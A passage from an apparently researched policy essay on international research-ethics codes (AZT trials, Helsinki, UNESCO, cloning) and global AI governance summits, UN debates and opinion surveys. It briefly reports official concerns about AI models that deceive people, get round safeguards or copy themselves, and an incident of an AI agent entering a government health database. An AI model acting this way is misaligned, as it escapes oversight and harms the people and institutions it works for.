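On 18 February 1998 CDC announced the Thai result in *Short-Course Regimen of AZT Proven Effective in Reducing Perinatal HIV Transmission* (1998). CDC's fuller report, *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery to Prevent Perinatal HIV Transmission* (1998), put the risk of infection at 9.2% with the short course and 18.6% with the placebo. Seventeen babies caught the virus in the short-course group and 35 in the placebo group, so giving every woman the short course would probably have spared about 18 more. CDC replaced the placebo with AZT in its Abidjan trial, and the National Academies record that researchers in Uganda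 stopped enrolling women the same day and then dropped their placebo groups.

The result supported the researchers on one technical point, the value of a placebo group. Some critics had suggested comparing the treated women with records of earlier patients instead. In the same Bangkok hospitals, 24.2% of untreated women had passed on the virus in 1993–94, but only 18.6% of the placebo group did so, and nobody knew why. Even if the pills had been useless, a comparison with the old records would have made them appear to cut infections by almost a quarter.

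That does not refute Lurie and Wolfe's own proposal, a trial in which every woman got AZT. Lallemant and his colleagues ran such a trial in Thailand with more than 1,400 women, varying how long mother and baby took the drug. They reported in 2000 that one shortened course worked about as well as the longest one, so a trial without a placebo was feasible and useful. But they stopped the shortest course early because about 10.5% of the babies on it had caught the virus, compared with 4.1% on the longest. A health ministry that could afford only the shortest course would still have wanted it, and would have needed to know how much better it was than no treatment. The right design therefore depended partly on whether the long course would ever become affordable, which nobody could be sure of in 1997.

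The publicity may have helped lower drug prices. Columbia University's account of the press coverage quotes the historian David Rothman, a critic of the trials, who doubted that drug companies would have changed their pricing policies without the coverage. Thailand made AZT part of a national programme within a few years. The people whose judgement was in dispute also got some help. In 2000 the Fogarty International Center, part of NIH, began paying for research ethics training in Africa and other poorer regions, according to Makerere University's *Fogarty program develops bioethics expertise in Uganda*.

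### Rewriting the Declaration of Helsinki

The dispute then turned to the wording of the Declaration of Helsinki. US health officials took "best proven" treatment to mean the best available in the country where the trial took place, while Angell took it to mean the best available anywhere. A draft revision discussed in 1999 would have entitled control groups only to the treatment they could have got outside the trial. In May of that year, Lurie and Wolfe (1999) warned in *Letter in the Lancet Responding to an Article on HIV/AIDS Prevention Trials* of attempts to weaken the declaration.

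The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, moved in the opposite direction, then partly reversed itself. The table shows the association's rule for trials where a proven treatment already exists, and how that rule would apply to the AZT trials.

| Version | When researchers may still use a placebo | Applied to the AZT trials |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | Every patient should get the "best proven" method | Disputed, because the text did not specify "best" where |
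| October 2000 | Never; a placebo is acceptable only if no proven method exists | Ruled out |
| 2002 clarification | If there are compelling scientific reasons, or if the condition is minor and the placebo adds no risk of serious harm | Arguably allowed |
| 2008 | If there are compelling scientific reasons and the placebo group runs no risk of serious or irreversible harm | Ruled out |
| 2013 and 2024 | As in 2008, but counting only the additional risk from missing the best proven treatment | Ruled out |

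The most important change in 2008 was from "or" to "and". Varmus and Satcher had offered scientific reasons, and under the 2002 clarification such reasons sufficed if they were strong enough. Since 2008 no scientific reason has been enough if a participant could suffer serious harm for lack of the proven treatment, as a baby who catches HIV plainly does. The association's October 2024 revision kept this rule almost word for word, replaced "subjects" with "participants" and added a duty to involve communities before, during and after the research.

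The critics had won the argument over the text of the Declaration of Helsinki, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, never adopted the stricter version of 2000. Its rules required foreign trials to follow the 1989 version or local law, whichever protected patients better. In April 2008 it removed the declaration altogether for foreign trials run outside its own permit system, and from October it required "good clinical practice" instead. This standard covers ethical review, informed consent and reliable data, but it has no equivalent of the declaration's placebo rule.

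The FDA explained that the World Medical Association could change the Declaration of Helsinki at any time, perhaps in ways that conflicted with American law. The government most often accused of writing other countries' rules was objecting that someone else wrote this one. The FDA replaced the declaration with a requirement for good clinical practice, and a smaller group, made up of regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan, wrote the best-known guideline on that subject. As with Japan and whaling, a dispute over how to apply a rule ended with a powerful state no longer recognising it.

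The Declaration of Helsinki kept some of its influence after the FDA dropped it, because leading medical journals still ask authors to confirm that they followed it and European law still refers to it. But a company that tests a drug abroad and wants only American approval no longer has to meet the declaration's placebo rule, unless the host country imposes it.

### UNESCO's declaration and the limits of cultural diversity

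Governments took up bioethics themselves at UNESCO, where the quarrel over world news had taken place in the 1970s. In 2003 they asked its International Bioethics Committee, a group of independent experts, to prepare a general declaration. Michael Kirby, an Australian judge, chaired the drafting group. Government experts then reworked the text at two meetings in 2005. On 19 October that year the member states adopted the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights by acclamation, without a vote.

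Governments could accept the UNESCO declaration partly because it is not binding, and partly because it takes no position on abortion, euthanasia or embryo research, issues that were certain to divide them. Most also had their own reasons to accept it. Western governments got provisions on individual consent and human rights. Developing countries got an article linking medical progress to essential medicines, food and clean water, and another on sharing the benefits of research.

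Article 12 of the UNESCO declaration directly addresses the charge of imperialism. It calls for "due regard" for cultural diversity and pluralism, but adds that these are "not to be invoked to infringe upon human dignity, human rights and fundamental freedoms". Governments had limited appeals to diversity in the same way at Vienna in 1993. Article 6 applies this limit to research on communities. Researchers may also seek the agreement of a community's representatives, but a leader's consent can never replace an individual's.

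The declaration had critics in the developing world. Willem Landman and Udo Schüklenk, writing as editors of the journal *Developing World Bioethics* in 2005, mocked the idea that a UN agency could establish universal truths by declaring them. They found the text vague and poorly argued, and thought UNESCO was the wrong body to write it. They wanted it to give reasons and guidance clear enough for a doctor or ethics committee to use. Their objection had little to do with whether the values were Western.

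Roberto Andorno, a legal scholar who had helped draft the declaration as a member of the committee, defended it in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2007. He argued that no UN agency has sole authority over bioethics, so UNESCO was not intruding on the WHO's role. He also argued that human rights were the best available common language for people with different philosophies and religions, and that a text nearly 200 states must accept has to be general, leaving national laws to supply the detail.

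The AZT trials are a fair test of the two views. The declaration requires ethical review in both the country that hosts a trial and the country that pays for it, and the Bangkok trial had both. It also requires research to respond to the host country's needs, and Mbidde would have said the Ugandan trials did. But it does not address placebos, so Landman and Schüklenk were right that it would not have resolved the hardest recent case in the field. Andorno can answer that the World Medical Association did try to resolve it, and lost the FDA's support. The declaration has been more useful for building institutions. UNESCO has since helped governments, many of them in Africa, set up national bioethics committees.

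### The cloning vote

Seven months before the acclamation in Paris, the UN General Assembly had failed to agree on human cloning. Its members had been close to consensus in 2001, when France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning (cloning to produce a baby). Hardly any government defended the practice, which UNESCO's members had already condemned in a 1997 declaration on the human genome.

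The United States, Costa Rica, the Vatican and others wanted the treaty to ban research cloning as well. In research cloning, scientists create a cloned embryo and take stem cells from it, which destroys the embryo. The British government had recently legalised this under licence, and China, Singapore, South Korea and Belgium also wanted to keep it legal. Supporters of a total ban held that an embryo is a human life. They also argued that research cloning needs large numbers of human eggs and that poor women would end up supplying them. This worry turned out to have some basis when it emerged in late 2005 that a celebrated South Korean cloning laboratory had used eggs from paid donors and from its own junior researchers.

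Neither side could pass its treaty. In November 2003 a General Assembly committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the matter, and a year later governments settled for a nonbinding declaration. The Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Governments that oppose research cloning can read "inasmuch as" to mean "because", while those that permit it can read the phrase as "to the extent that" and leave their policies unchanged.

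| Vote | Some of the states |
|---|---|
| For (84) | United States, Germany, Italy, Mexico, Kenya, Saudi Arabia |
| Against (34) | United Kingdom, France, China, India, Brazil, Japan |
| Abstained (37) | Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Turkey |

In the cloning vote, the United States was promoting a moral view that others resisted as particular to certain religions and cultures. South Korea's delegate objected that "human life" meant different things in different countries, cultures and religions. The objection was to the declaration's content, and an Asian government might have made a similar one about human rights at Bangkok in 1993. But Britain and France voted with China and India, while Kenya and Saudi Arabia voted with the United States. Negotiators therefore cannot assume that the charge of imperialism will come only from the South.

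The ambiguous wording did not persuade the states that voted against the declaration. The British ambassador described it as weak and far from any consensus, and Britain went on licensing research cloning. More importantly, there is still no treaty against reproductive cloning, which nearly everyone had wanted in 2001. The states that insisted on a total ban tied the ban on reproductive cloning, which had almost universal support, to a ban on research cloning, which divided the Assembly, and neither became binding.

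### Codes written with the people they protect

The people whom researchers study had played little part in writing any of these texts. The San, traditionally hunter-gatherers and among the oldest populations of southern Africa, have been studied for generations and have many grievances about it. In the 1990s a South African state laboratory patented an appetite suppressant from the hoodia plant, which the San chewed to stave off hunger, and licensed it to a British company without asking them. The company's head later said he had believed the people who used the plant were extinct. The San negotiated a share of the royalties in 2003, but the drug never reached the market. In 2010 geneticists published the genomes of San men with each man's consent, and San leaders complained that nobody had consulted the community.

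In March 2017 the South African San Council launched the San Code of Research Ethics, probably the first such code by an Indigenous people in Africa. It is based on respect, honesty, justice and fairness, care, and process. The process requirement is that researchers submit their proposals to the San for approval. The code also asks them to avoid academic language, report their findings back, and offer benefits such as jobs and training. It opens by demanding respect "not only for individuals but also for the community", in response to the geneticists. The San had help from lawyers and from TRUST, an EU-funded research project. Outsiders therefore paid for the process, but San leaders and community members supplied the grievances and decided what the code would require.

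The TRUST project followed it in 2018 with the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings, which has 23 short articles and takes its values from the San's. TRUST also consulted sex workers in Nairobi, whom HIV researchers had studied for decades. The global code addresses the problem of the AZT trials. Under the code, researchers should not do in a poorer country what a richer one would prohibit. If local conditions justify an exception, researchers and local stakeholders must agree on it and publish their reasons. The Ugandans' judgement would have counted under this rule in 1997, but NIH and CDC would have had to show that people outside the research profession agreed with it.

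Funders and publishers have adopted the global code faster than most such documents. A partnership of European and African governments that pays for clinical trials adopted it in 2018, and the European Commission made it a reference document for its research grants. In 2022 the publisher of *Nature* began encouraging authors who work in poorer settings to follow it and to describe how local researchers took part. These steps have some force, because a scientist who ignores a funder may lose a grant, but there is much less evidence on whether researchers now behave differently in the field. No funder backs the San code, which depends on communities' willingness to turn researchers away. It represents three San communities in South Africa, while most San live in Botswana and Namibia.

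## What governments have objected to in the AI talks since 2023

Governments wrote their first joint text on frontier AI with hardly any public argument about whose values it expressed. Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted other governments to declare that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", and Fortune (2023) reported two weeks before the summit that a draft was already circulating. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

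China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria all signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. The text let each government classify risks according to "national circumstances" and welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI skills and institutions. But Britain chose the guests and, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, so most UN members had no part in the declaration.

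By early 2026 three times as many governments were signing the summits' declarations, and frontier risk had vanished from them.

| Summit | Theme | What governments agreed about frontier risk | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety | The most capable models could cause catastrophic harm | United States, China, India and 25 others |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Named specific dangers and planned thresholds for "severe" risk | United States and India, but not China |
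| Paris, February 2025 | Action | Noted the earlier voluntary commitments | China and India, but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact | Nothing | United States, China, India and Britain |
| Geneva, June 2027 | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | Not yet written | |

### From safety to impact

South Korea, which chaired the second summit with Britain, dropped "safety" from the event's name and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers promised joint research with developing countries and recognised that testing methods should account for cultural and linguistic diversity.

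The wider agenda did not weaken the section on risk. The Bletchley Declaration had referred to "issues of control", while the Seoul ministers described models that deceive people, get round safeguards or copy themselves without permission. They also hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit on when a model's risks become severe. Ministers from 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, agreed to this.

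The next summit, in Paris, set no thresholds. Its statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) has three sentences on trust and safety. Governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on AI's risks to the integrity of information. Their new initiatives concerned public-interest AI, energy and jobs. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that researchers and companies had to present their work on security threats in hotels around the city.

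Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration from the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, for different reasons. A British spokesperson said the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. The Americans reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity and the environment. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

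India called its summit the AI Impact Summit and organised the declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars, such as skills, science and access to AI resources. The declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) does not contain the words "frontier", "risk" or "safety", but it uses "voluntary" ten times. Its closest reference to safety is the line "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Companies made separate "frontier" pledges, but Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes these as commitments to gather evidence on how people use AI.

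After the Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh warned against trying to steer the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals. He thought a single meeting on extreme risks, economic growth and inclusion would produce weak results on all three, and that severe risks needed their own talks among the countries and experts most involved. The results in Paris and New Delhi support his view, and nine governments did roughly what he suggested when they signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026. Seoul is the counterexample, because ministers there widened the agenda and sharpened the language on risk in the same document. It is not yet clear whether ministers can do both again in Geneva.

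### Who wanted the change

At least in Paris, the shift away from safety seems to have been France's choice rather than a concession to developing countries. France had settled on the word "Action" by May 2024, when ministers in Seoul were already referring to the "AI Action Summit in France". President Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investment, according to CSIS, and France announced more than €109 billion in investment around the event.

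This was also six months before Donald Trump won the American election, so his administration did not cause the rebranding. It may have influenced the statement. According to RUSI, the *Times* reported that the United States had demanded that the text not mention existential risk, the United Nations or AI's effect on the environment. The published statement mentions the last two, so the Americans got at most one of these demands. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that a draft dated 30 January, ten days after Trump took office, already said very little about risk.

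The companies used the Paris summit to show off new products, but by then many had published the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The G7, which has no developing members, made a similar shift towards benefits. According to Lawfare, its 2023 code of conduct concentrated heavily on risk, and later texts gave more attention to benefits.

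In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford welcomed the Paris text as a move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats. The view that talk of catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms therefore has Western supporters.

The host in New Delhi was itself a developing country, which makes the pressures harder to separate. India had co-hosted the Paris summit (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*) and wanted its own summit to focus on development. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credited India with "widen[ing] the lens". Singh (2026), introducing a collection of essays for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that the summit had established development as a legitimate basis for cooperation on AI, to be taken up alongside safety rather than after it.

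That argument does not require anyone to drop safety, and India probably had a more practical reason for leaving the safety language so vague. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, delayed publishing the declaration to gather more signatories. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, as quoted in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. Nobody diluted the wording on security at the summit, since it had not changed from the 10 February draft preserved in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). India was also seeking closer ties with Washington. Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that during the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and minerals.

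Some of the sharpest criticism of this outcome came from advocates for the global South. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* (2026) accused India of choosing prestige over principle and complained that the declaration left safety to "industry-led voluntary measures". It called for a binding global agreement and a precautionary approach to AI. On this evidence, developing countries mostly asked the summits to cover more subjects. Hosts who wanted investment and signatures were the ones who dropped frontier risk, and from 2025 the American government gave them another reason to do so.

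### At the United Nations

The General Assembly had a wider membership and took up a broader subject. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which concerned "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems for sustainable development. In July China sponsored another, on helping developing countries build their capacity to use AI. Governments adopted both without a vote.

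The August 2025 resolution on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue also passed without a vote. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, asked for the full inclusion of developing countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. He warned against mistaking the group's flexibility in the negotiations for a retreat from its priorities, chiefly help with capacity-building and a meaningful part in AI talks.

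The agreement broke down before the experts took their seats. In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on their appointment and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of a Russian nominee with links to a state-owned bank. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records the American delegate objecting "with sovereignty in mind" to a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. According to Newsday, America's European allies voted with Russia, China and much of the developing world.

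Delegations from 163 countries then came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, described the Dialogue's safety session in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). The organisers had framed the session around making national rules compatible, which assumed that countries already agreed on what safety was. Scientists warned that frontier models could deceive people, and a middle group of governments wanted common standards.

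Most delegates from the Global South talked about power and capacity instead. Pakistan's delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. South Africa's delegate wanted frameworks that reflected the realities of developing countries, which was mainly a complaint about what the frameworks covered. Costa Rica's science minister made the less familiar point that a few places produce most of the evidence about AI's risks because they have most of the AI infrastructure.

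Costa Rica's objection is harder to meet than the others because a country with a seat in the negotiations can still depend on American or British laboratories to tell it what the dangers are. It would need the equipment and people to run its own tests. The Dialogue's co-chairs came close to saying this in their summary, which noted some convergence on the need to build capacity and not only provide access, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

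Campaigners at the Dialogue were blunter than the governments. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), written by two Southern coalitions, accused the AI industry of consolidating "the neocolonial structures of development". The accusation covers Chinese as well as American corporations, and the coalitions wanted firmer control of both. They also asked governments to apply the climate treaties' principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to AI.

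### Five speeches in September 2026

At the General Assembly that September, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from only five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix collected what governments other than China and the Western AI powers said that week. Five of the statements are grouped below.

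| Speaker | Position | Main complaint | Concession that would come closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashim Shettima, Nigeria | "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" | Distribution, with some content | Assured access to useful AI |
| Ishaq Dar, Pakistan | Slowing AI must not let a few countries or companies control it | Distribution and authorship | Access, and talks that every state can join |
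| S. Jaishankar, India | Each nation has a right to develop its own models for its own priorities | Distribution | Limits that newcomers can meet on the same terms as today's leaders |
| Mia Mottley, Barbados | AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" | Authorship | A part in the drafting |
| Ronald Lamola, South Africa | Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules", and should process more of its own minerals | Authorship and distribution | A part in the drafting, and investment |

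Nigeria's statement is the hardest to classify. Shettima seems to have been objecting to the weight that others gave the dangers of AI, at a time when his country had seen few of the benefits. He listed what AI could do for health care, education and farming. "Paranoia" sounds like a rejection of the whole idea of severe risk, which would be a complaint about content, but he acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war, and Nigeria had signed the texts at Bletchley and Seoul.

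India's claim that every nation has a right to build its own models is the hardest to reconcile with a limit on frontier models. Barbados and South Africa asked for a role in making rules, which a drafter can offer. An unqualified right to build models would conflict with any promise to halt. India probably does not mean the right to be unqualified, since it signed the Seoul statement on severe risks, but a negotiator would need a concrete text to find out.

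None of the five argued, in the passages Jahangir and Hendrix quote, that safety is a foreign value. None alleged a double standard either, which is surprising because they easily could have. The complaint about values is easier to find among scholars. Ahmed, in *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance*, calls the export of Western ethical frameworks "a form of ethical imperialism". Her examples are privacy law and European regulation, which concern matters that societies arrange differently, and she does not discuss rules against helping someone make a biological weapon.

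Developing countries disagreed about regulation. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey called for a UN convention on AI, while President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate before harm occurred. Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide.

### Harms that frontier tests miss

Orembo develops the scope complaint most fully. She distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which come from how and where people use it. AI safety institutes mostly test for model risks, which she accepts are legitimate concerns. But she thinks many of the harms Africans already suffer come from much more ordinary systems.

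Her examples include credit scoring that excludes informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens can't realistically refuse, and automated welfare decisions that can't be appealed. In each case the model may work as its makers intended, and the damage depends on the institutions around it, so frontier evaluations done in London could miss harms that occur in Nairobi.

She adds that the usual safety instruments assume institutions that many countries lack. A company's transparency report, for example, has no effect without courts, regulators and journalists who can act on what it reveals.

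Orembo also cites the UN scientific panel, which found that AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South and that systems are least predictable where resources are scarce. The panel described translation systems that had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Safety institutes rarely catch such errors because they seldom test in the affected languages. Orembo proposes a regional institute under the African Union, since few of the continent's 54 countries could afford their own, and wants international tests to include African languages and settings.

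The reply is that severe model risks also reach countries that build no models. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that, on the day the Security Council discussed AI, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia had not developed the agent or chosen to deploy it. An engineered virus would also spread to countries with no AI industry. Orembo's own point about weak institutions strengthens this reply, because a government with few virologists or cybersecurity staff would find it harder to detect an attack and recover.

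She is right that frontier tests are incomplete, but this does not make them parochial. It is harder to decide how much of her list belongs in a frontier agreement. A laboratory could add medical translation in Hausa or Amharic to its tests fairly cheaply, and the Seoul ministers had already accepted the principle when they asked for attention to linguistic diversity. But testing a model would not create a right of appeal against a welfare decision, because such a right requires national law and officials to enforce it.

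Countries can also share the work of testing for model risk much more easily than the work of testing for deployment risk. A competent test of whether a model can help make a weapon is useful to every country, whoever runs it, but a test of how a credit-scoring system treats market traders in Lagos reveals little about its effects in Lima. Africa would therefore need investment in its own evaluators even if the safety institutes did everything Orembo asks.

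### The American objection to global governance

The United States makes a version of the charge in which it is the victim. Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI altogether at New Delhi and repeated the objection at the Security Council seven months later. The complaint is that most UN members would be writing rules that mainly bind American companies.

Making commitments nonbinding has had mixed results with the United States. It signed at New Delhi, where everything was voluntary, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) took this as a possible sign of openness to nonbinding cooperation. That suggests its objection to binding rules is sincere. But the United States also voted against the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel, which writes reports and can't bind anyone. The US delegate objected to the UN trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide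 economic and strategic competition, which sounds more like concern for America's lead than for its sovereignty.

American companies only partly share their government's objection. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for safeguards, but their requests are weak evidence of what Americans want, because established companies can gain from rules that burden newcomers.

The objection looks most tactical when compared with how the United States treats other countries. The same administration promotes exports of American chips, cloud services and models, which Kratsios calls the "gold standard". Emrys Schoemaker points out in *The Politics of Inevitability* (The Global, 2026) that membership of Pax Silica depends on geopolitical alignment, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body answerable to Washington. Countries that depend on American technology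 would then live under rules they had no part in writing, which the United States refuses to do itself.

Kratsios could answer that nobody has to buy American technology, and that the export programme lets customers keep sensitive data at home. That is a fair point for countries with alternatives, but Schoemaker doubts that poorer states have many. The United States does not reject every international arrangement, since it has accepted a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents. Under President Biden, it also sponsored the General Assembly's first AI resolution and signed at Seoul. The present objection is therefore one administration's policy, though it is sincere with regard to binding global bodies.

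### The Chinese objection to hegemony

China's complaint is mostly about distribution. Its ambassador put it to the Security Council as a warning about "digital hegemony". The chair's statement from China's World AI Conference, printed in Beijing Review's *Full text* (2026), called for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power" so that the Global South could benefit equally. The grievance is real, because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China to slow its progress.

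Nobody has tested the grievance by offering to ease those restrictions in return for Chinese commitments on frontier models, but the texts China has signed give some indication. It accepted the summit declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and voted for the scientific panel. It did not join the Seoul statement, the Finnish and Norwegian call or the separate Paris Declaration, which went furthest on testing or severe risk.

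China seems to welcome general statements of concern but avoid specific duties, as a country trying to catch up might. Dislike of Western authorship does not explain this pattern well, because China signed the Bletchley declaration even though Britain hosted the summit and pushed for the declaration's strongest wording. Chinese officials do offer cooperation on safety, as vice premier Zhang Guoqing did at Paris, according to PYMNTS, but so far the offer has not extended to thresholds.

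China is also inconsistent about participation. It wants the UN to give every country a voice, but it has set up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Developing countries have no more say over Chinese AI companies than over American ones.

China has something to offer governments that worry about being shut out, as Pakistan's does. The Shanghai statement promotes open-source AI, and Chinese companies publish strong open-weight models, which are more useful to these governments than a seat on a committee. The models also make a safety agreement harder to enforce, because users can remove the safeguards.

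## Whether concern about frontier AI is a Western concern

Few governments have argued outright that AI safety is a foreign value, but words like "paranoia" suggest the idea. A drafter needs to know whether that is true. If only people in the West feared that AI might escape human control or help someone build a weapon, a commitment to prevent those things would be parochial, and the content complaint would be valid.

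People outside the West may worry about severe harm from AI without putting that worry ahead of others. A health minister in Accra may believe that an engineered pandemic is a real danger and still spend most of her budget on malaria. Her priorities give her a reason to want malaria on the agenda too, but they don't show that she would be indifferent to a rule against engineering viruses.

### What the surveys asked

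Five large surveys since late 2024 cover both richer and poorer countries. The pollsters were the Pew Research Center, Ipsos, the accounting firm KPMG with the University of Melbourne, the British firm Public First, and Kekst CNC, which works for the Munich Security Conference.

| Survey | Who answered | What the pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, spring 2025 | 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus a separate American sample | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned, more excited, or equally both? | In the median country, 34% more concerned, 42% equally both, 16% more excited |
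| Ipsos, 2025 | Adults in 30 countries, mostly online | Do products and services that use AI make you nervous? | Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points in a year |
| KPMG and Melbourne, 2024–25 | About 48,000 people in 47 countries, online | Do you trust AI, and what benefits and risks do you expect? | 83% expected a wide range of benefits |
| Public First, June 2026 | Over 18,000 people in 15 countries | What will be your top concerns over the next five years? | Just over a third included AI |
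| Munich Security Index, November 2025 | 11,099 people in 11 countries, online | How great a risk does each of 32 things pose to your country? | AI has risen up the list since 2021, more in rich countries |

The Pew answers don't divide neatly between the West and everyone else. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported that only Italy matched them, with South Korea at 16% and India at 19%. But *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) also put Brazil near the top, at about half. South Korea, a rich American ally, was the least concerned country.

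India's low figure is hard to interpret because many Indians know little about AI, and people who have barely heard of a technology have not considered its dangers and dismissed them. According to Futurism, only 14% of adults in India and 12% in Kenya had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with roughly half in Japan, Germany and France. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the rise in nervousness that Ipsos measured in India as the sharpest anywhere, which suggests that opinion there is still forming.

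The KPMG survey found more trust in AI in emerging economies than in rich ones, according to The Star's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025). People can expect a technology to help them and also want it controlled, so this doesn't prove that poorer countries don't share the West's fears. About three-quarters of the people KPMG surveyed wanted international laws on AI. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), which tracks AI brands in more than 40 countries, found distrust of them concentrated in the rich English-speaking countries, which are a small part of the West.

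Most of these questions are about AI in daily life, which for most people probably means chatbots, jobs and fake videos. Public First's poll was more relevant to frontier risk. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, the most common fears were losing jobs, losing human control over advanced AI, and misuse by bad actors, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Seven of the 15 countries polled were emerging economies: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam.

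GZERO Media did not break down the fear of losing control by country, so that fear may be more common in rich countries. In the poll, Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Vice President Shettima's speech to the General Assembly, which listed many things AI could do for Nigeria, was therefore close to public opinion at home.

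### Who the pollsters miss

Online panels leave out people who are offline, who can be a large part of the population in poorer countries. Pollsters usually weight their samples, counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the country's mix of ages, incomes and education. Weighting can't fully make up for the missing people, because a 50-year-old farmer who joins an online panel probably differs from one who has never used the internet. Ipsos cautions that its samples in countries such as India, Indonesia and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

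The people online surveys leave out may have the most experience of the harms Orembo described, such as automated welfare decisions, and the least experience of chatbots. An online survey in a poor country can therefore show what citizens with internet access think, and officials there probably hear from those citizens most. But it can't support a claim about what "Africans" or "Indians" believe.

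The Pew Research Center avoided much of this by interviewing people face to face in India, Kenya and Nigeria, among other places. But many respondents had little knowledge of AI on which to base their answers. In the median country, 47% had heard a little about AI and 14% had heard nothing.

An older Gallup poll, conducted in 2019 for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, covered more countries. Gallup interviewed about 150,000 people in 142 countries, by telephone or in person, and asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. About 49% in Latin America and the Caribbean expected mostly harm, compared with 47% in North America and 11% in East Asia. The answers predate ChatGPT and don't reliably indicate current levels of worry, but they show that Latin Americans were at least as suspicious of AI as North Americans before American companies began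 publicly warning about the dangers of their own products.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tries to collect more than yes-or-no answers. In its Global Dialogues, people explain their views online and respond to one another's. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Each country has too few participants for national comparisons. The organisation's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the eighth round, in which 1,041 people from 64 countries took part, an average of 16 per country.

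China is the largest gap in the polling. Pew and Public First did not poll there, and the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) advises caution about its own Chinese results because people in autocracies may not speak freely. The views of Chinese officials are much better documented than those of the Chinese public.

### Where AI ranks among other dangers

The Munich index is the best of these surveys for comparing AI with other worries. For each of 32 risks, people rated how serious it was, how much damage it would do, how soon it might happen, whether it was growing, and how well prepared their country was. The pollsters combined the five answers into one score.

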